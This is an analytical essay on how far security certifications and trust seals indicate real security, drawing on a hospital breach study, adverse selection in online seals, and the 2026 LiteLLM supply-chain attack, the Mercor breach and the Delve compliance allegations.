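Certificates are meant to show that an organisation has adopted certain practices, but organisations can adopt a practice without making much use of it. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017), Angst, Block and colleagues looked for the consequences of this in American hospitals. They followed between 3,998 and 5,882 hospitals a year from 2005 to 2013, recording how many of ten security technologies (such as firewalls, encryption and fingerprint readers) each hospital had and whether it suffered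 a data breach. The study is indirect evidence about certificates because it examined security products in a regulated industry.

Angst and colleagues wanted to separate symbolic adopters, which buy security for the sake of appearances, from substantive adopters, which build it into daily work. Nobody can observe this difference in a database. They therefore used a statistical model that sorts hospitals into two groups by how their risk of a breach changed over the years. In simplified form, the model for each group is

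log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bS + (c + dS)t,

where p is the chance of a breach in a given year, S is the hospital's average number of security technologies, and t is the number of years since 2005. The numbers a, b, c and d can differ between the groups. A positive d means that breaches rose faster in hospitals with more technology.

The risk climbed steeply in one group, which Angst and colleagues called symbolic, and levelled off after 2006 in the other, which they called substantive. Older, smaller, for-profit and faith-based hospitals were more likely to be in the symbolic group, as were hospitals in smaller chains and those slow to adopt new technology. This fitted the theory that hospitals with little money or outside scrutiny settle for appearances. Contrary to the prediction, teaching hospitals were more likely to be in the substantive group.

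The result fits the idea that a security product does little good when nobody uses it properly, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The model put hospitals in the symbolic group because of their pattern of breaches, so this group's higher number of breaches is expected. The independent evidence is the characteristics associated with each group, but these could affect breaches for other reasons, since an old hospital, for example, may have old computers.

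The figure of 938 breaches also needs care because it counts the hospitals affected each year, so a single stolen laptop at a large chain could account for dozens. When a chain had a breach, Angst and colleagues counted it against every hospital in the chain, reasoning that hospitals in most chains share one patient index. They found 515 hospitals with breaches between 2005 and 2010, while an earlier study that did not count this way found 234.

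The symbolic group is probably also small. The model estimated that hospitals in this group had a risk of a breach in 2013 about 38 percentage points higher than those in the other group, but only 121 of the 5,882 hospitals (2.1%) had a breach that year. If the model roughly fits these totals, the symbolic group can include at most about one hospital in twenty. The "symbolic adopters" may just be a few hospitals that did badly towards the end of the period.

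More surprisingly, extra security technology was not associated with fewer breaches in the substantive group either. The estimates of b and d were 0.38 and 0.02 for the substantive hospitals and −0.12 and 0.06 for the symbolic ones. Taken at face value, they imply that in 2013 each extra technology was associated with about 70% higher odds of a breach in the substantive group and 40% higher odds in the symbolic one. Angst and colleagues had expected the opposite, and they suggest that well-protected hospitals attract hackers or have more worth stealing. To test whether breaches had led hospitals to buy more security, they compared purchases in one year with breaches in another, and the results hardly changed. Another possible explanation is that hospitals with intrusion detection systems find breaches that other hospitals miss.

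An insurer that counts controls may misjudge a supplier's risk, because a supplier that lists ten security products may be no safer than one that lists four.

### When a badge attracts the wrong applicants

In the insurance example, the careful firms sought the certificate, but certificates can also attract less trustworthy organisations. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman checked websites that displayed privacy seals against independent tests of whether sites sent spam or spread malicious software. Sites with the seal of TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. A stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau did not show this pattern.

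Economists call the cause adverse selection. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a dubious site may not be able to sell anything without one. If the issuer barely checks applicants, the least trustworthy sites are the most eager to buy a seal.

Suppose there are 900 honest sites and 100 dubious ones. A fifth of the honest sites (180) and three fifths of the dubious ones (60) apply for a seal. The share of certified sites that are dubious then depends on how many dubious applicants the issuer turns away.

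| | Issuer accepts everyone | Issuer rejects 90% of dubious applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Honest sites with the seal | 180 | 180 |
| Dubious sites with the seal | 60 | 6 |
| Dubious share of sites with the seal | 25% | 3% |
| Dubious share of sites without it | 5% | 12% |

The applicants are the same in both columns, so the checking alone turns the seal from a bad sign into a good one. Strict checking probably also discourages dubious sites from applying, since they would pay the fee and be refused.

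Some of the same incentives apply to security certification. A young software company with no reputation needs a SOC 2 report to sell to a bank, and has reason to choose the quickest and cheapest auditor. Most such companies are probably just in a hurry, not dishonest. But the value of their reports depends on how well the auditor checks, which a customer can seldom see.

### How attackers hijacked LiteLLM

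LiteLLM is an open-source AI gateway, a program that lets developers use more than 100 language models through a single interface and track costs. The insurer's claims assistant might use a library like this to reach its rented model. According to TechInformed, LiteLLM claimed SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 certification on one page of its website, and on another offered paying customers SOC 2 Type I, SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 reports. The two pages are compatible, because a company can hold both types of SOC 2 report, and many get the Type I first. Both pages listed Type II, the stronger type, which tests controls over a period.

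The attack began with another company's product. On 19 March 2026, according to Aqua Security, which maintains a security scanner called Trivy, an attacker used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of it. LiteLLM ran Trivy automatically to check its own software for flaws. In Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief explain how they believe the scanner led to the hijacked releases:

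1. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy, meaning that it had not fixed which version to use. Its build system, the set of automated steps that test and publish new releases, fetched a malicious version.
2. All the steps ran in one shared environment, so the scanner could see what belonged to the others.
3. That environment held the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The scanner had no use for them, but it could read them.
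4. The attackers used the credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public store from which Python programmers install packages. The first went up at 10:39 UTC on 24 March.

The upload bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process, and nobody had changed the public source code, so a customer who inspected that code would have found nothing wrong.

The malicious versions searched each computer for passwords, cloud credentials and other keys and sent them to a web address that imitated LiteLLM's own. One version ran whenever any Python program started. TechInformed reports that FutureSearch, which says it first alerted PyPI, noticed the attack because a bug in the malware made a computer crash. Without that bug, the theft might have gone on for much longer.

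According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), customers were safe if they used its hosted service, stayed on an older version, or ran the official ready-made container, which pins its components. LiteLLM had not taken that precaution with its own scanner.

The defences that the insurer considered against a compromised supplier would have worked well in this case. Staying on a reviewed version would have avoided the malware. Keeping the payment credential in a separate service would have hidden it from the malware. Blocking unfamiliar addresses would have stopped the malware from sending out the other stolen keys, unless somebody had approved the imitation address by mistake. Such and colleagues found prompt updating to be the most useful of the five Cyber Essentials controls, but in this case the malware reached customers who updated at the wrong moment. Waiting a few days before installing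 an ordinary release, as LiteLLM now plans to do with its own components, reduces this risk but leaves known flaws open slightly longer.

### Forty minutes or three hours

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. *SOC 2 Won't Save You From Supply Chain Attacks* (Zhu, 2026), by the head of a company that sells monitoring software, gives three hours. The 40-minute figure is better supported because it ends at a specific event, the quarantine, although LiteLLM has an interest in reporting a short exposure. Three hours matches neither the quarantine nor the final deletion of the packages, which LiteLLM says happened before 16:00, up to five hours and 21 minutes after the first upload.

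A customer checking its own computers should use the longest period. LiteLLM says anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 may be affected. Stolen credentials keep working until their owners replace them, so the harm could continue long after the packages were removed.

The difference between 40 minutes and three hours matters for estimates of scale. TechInformed cites 3,477,808 downloads of LiteLLM in one day at the end of March. That rate gives about 97,000 downloads in 40 minutes and 435,000 in three hours. Both are upper estimates, since many of those downloads would be of older, harmless versions, and one build system can download the same package many times a day.

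OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide*, an AI-generated summary, states that the attack affected over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. The 434,000 figure is suspiciously close to LiteLLM's average downloads over three hours. This may be a coincidence, but if someone calculated the figure from downloads, it is not a count of pipelines found to be infected.

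### The breach at Mercor

The best-known victim of the attack on LiteLLM is Mercor, a company valued at $10 billion that hires people to help train AI models. Its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor confirmed that the attack led to a major data breach (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

The size of the theft is less certain. Strike Graph, a compliance company, reports that the extortion group Lapsus$ claims to have taken 4 terabytes, including source code, a user database, and about 3 terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. As an extortion group, Lapsus$ has a reason to exaggerate. One of the first lawsuits alleges that the breach exposed the data of more than 40,000 people, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. Bindley (2026), writing in the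 Wall Street Journal, counted at least seven class actions by late April and described the allegedly exposed material as recorded job interviews, screenshots of workers' computers, and facial data, which people cannot change as they would a stolen password.

The malware in LiteLLM explains how the attackers could have got their first credentials, but not why those credentials gave them access to so much. According to Strike Graph, they moved from system to system inside Mercor. If that is right, narrower permissions at Mercor would have limited the loss, however the attackers got in. ComplianceHub notes that one of the suits filed on 1 April names only Mercor and accuses it of inadequate security, without blaming its suppliers. None of this has much to do with AI models, although the stolen recordings came from Mercor's AI interviews with applicants.

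### The allegations against Delve

Two days after the attack, TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026) reported that LiteLLM had obtained its certifications with help from Delve, a start-up that sold software to automate compliance. Earlier in March, an anonymous group calling itself DeepDelver, apparently made up of former Delve customers, had accused the company of producing fake evidence.

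WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* gives the most detail. WeMoral sells whistleblowing software and uses the case to advertise it, so its account needs some caution. According to DeepDelver, 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports used the same text. All 259 Type II reports contained the same conclusion with the same missing word, and the same meaningless string of letters as test data. Some conclusions were supposedly written before the customer supplied any evidence. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, also reports the allegation that Delve's "US-based auditors" were shells for dubious foreign firms.

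Shared wording is weak evidence by itself, because auditors use templates. What the shared sentence says is stronger evidence: that there had been no security incidents. If each of 259 companies had a 1% chance of an incident worth reporting, the chance that none of them had one would be 0.99²⁵⁹, or about 7%. If each had a 5% chance, the chance of no incidents would be less than one in half a million. A customer who saw only one of the reports could not have noticed the pattern.

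Delve denies the accusations. It says it does not carry out audits or issue fake reports, independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and customers can bring their own auditor. It describes the identical material as draft templates. Its founders said that a malicious actor had bought the service under false pretences and taken internal data. Delve also offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in. Even if independent auditors issue the reports, that does not show that they checked anything.

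On 30 March, LiteLLM announced that it would seek new certifications with the help of Vanta, a rival of Delve, and find independent auditors. LiteLLM did not mention Delve in the announcement. The start-up programme Y Combinator dropped Delve in early April. On 21 April, the law firm Hausfeld and another firm filed a proposed class action in a federal court in California, according to Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*. Bloomberg Law reports that five plaintiffs accuse Mercor, Delve and LiteLLM of negligently failing to protect personal information. No court had yet decided whether the accusations were true, and Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* treats the claims as disputed.

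If the accusations are true, the harm extends well beyond LiteLLM. The Tech points out that some of Delve's customers handle American health records and could have wrongly believed they were complying with the law. But the accusations do not establish that anyone fabricated LiteLLM's own reports.

### Why the badges did not help

A break-in at a company with these certifications has three possible explanations. The standards may not have required the controls that would have stopped it, LiteLLM may have lacked controls that the standards required, or it may have had sound controls that failed anyway.

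Both standards address every cause that LiteLLM identified, but in general terms. The last column of the table lists the repairs LiteLLM described within days of the attack.

| Cause | Related control in ISO 27001 | Related criterion in SOC 2 | LiteLLM's repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner not pinned to a version | Managing security in the technology supply chain | Managing risks from vendors | Pin components, and wait before adopting new versions |
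| One environment for all build steps | Separating development, testing and production | Giving access according to role and least privilege | Run tests, scans and publishing in isolation |
| Long-lived publishing credentials that any step could read | Managing passwords and keys, and restricting privileged access | Restricting access to protected information | Use short-lived credentials |
| Upload outside the normal release process | Managing changes to systems | Authorising, testing and approving changes | Sign releases so that customers can verify their origin |

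LiteLLM's account offers little support for the third explanation. The attackers got in through the scanner, which was itself a working control, and LiteLLM had not built a barrier between it and the credentials. Everything in the last column was known practice before the attack, and LiteLLM was able to start on it within three days.

So the safeguards were missing, which favours the second explanation. It is harder to tell whether LiteLLM also violated the standards. Neither standard requires a company to pin the version of its security scanner, because both leave such details to the company. An auditor could have accepted a policy of reviewing vendors without asking how the build system fetches Trivy. In that case LiteLLM complied and the standard required too little, which is the first explanation. The audits of the standards found the same weakness.

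LiteLLM's SOC 2 report could largely explain how the company was certified despite the weakness in its build system. If the report describes isolated builds and short-lived credentials, somebody certified controls that did not exist. If it describes the build system as it was, the auditor saw the weakness and accepted it. If it leaves out the build system, the certification did not cover the part of LiteLLM that the attackers used.

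The Delve affair makes the second explanation more plausible without proving it. A fabricated audit would not have caused the attack, since an honest one might have missed the same weakness. The malicious scanner had existed for only five days, so no yearly audit could have caught it. At best, an auditor could have noticed months earlier that any tool in the build system could read the publishing credentials. A good auditor would have asked about that access, but SOC 2 auditors work from samples, and we cannot know whether the sample would have included it.

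Mondaq recommends that customers check what a SOC 2 report covers, when the testing took place, what has changed since, and who did the audit. This is sound advice, but it would not necessarily have protected a LiteLLM customer, because a fabricated report can pass all four checks. The insurer can also ask a supplier directly which programs can read its key for publishing updates. Before 24 March, a truthful answer from LiteLLM would have been that every tool in its build system could.
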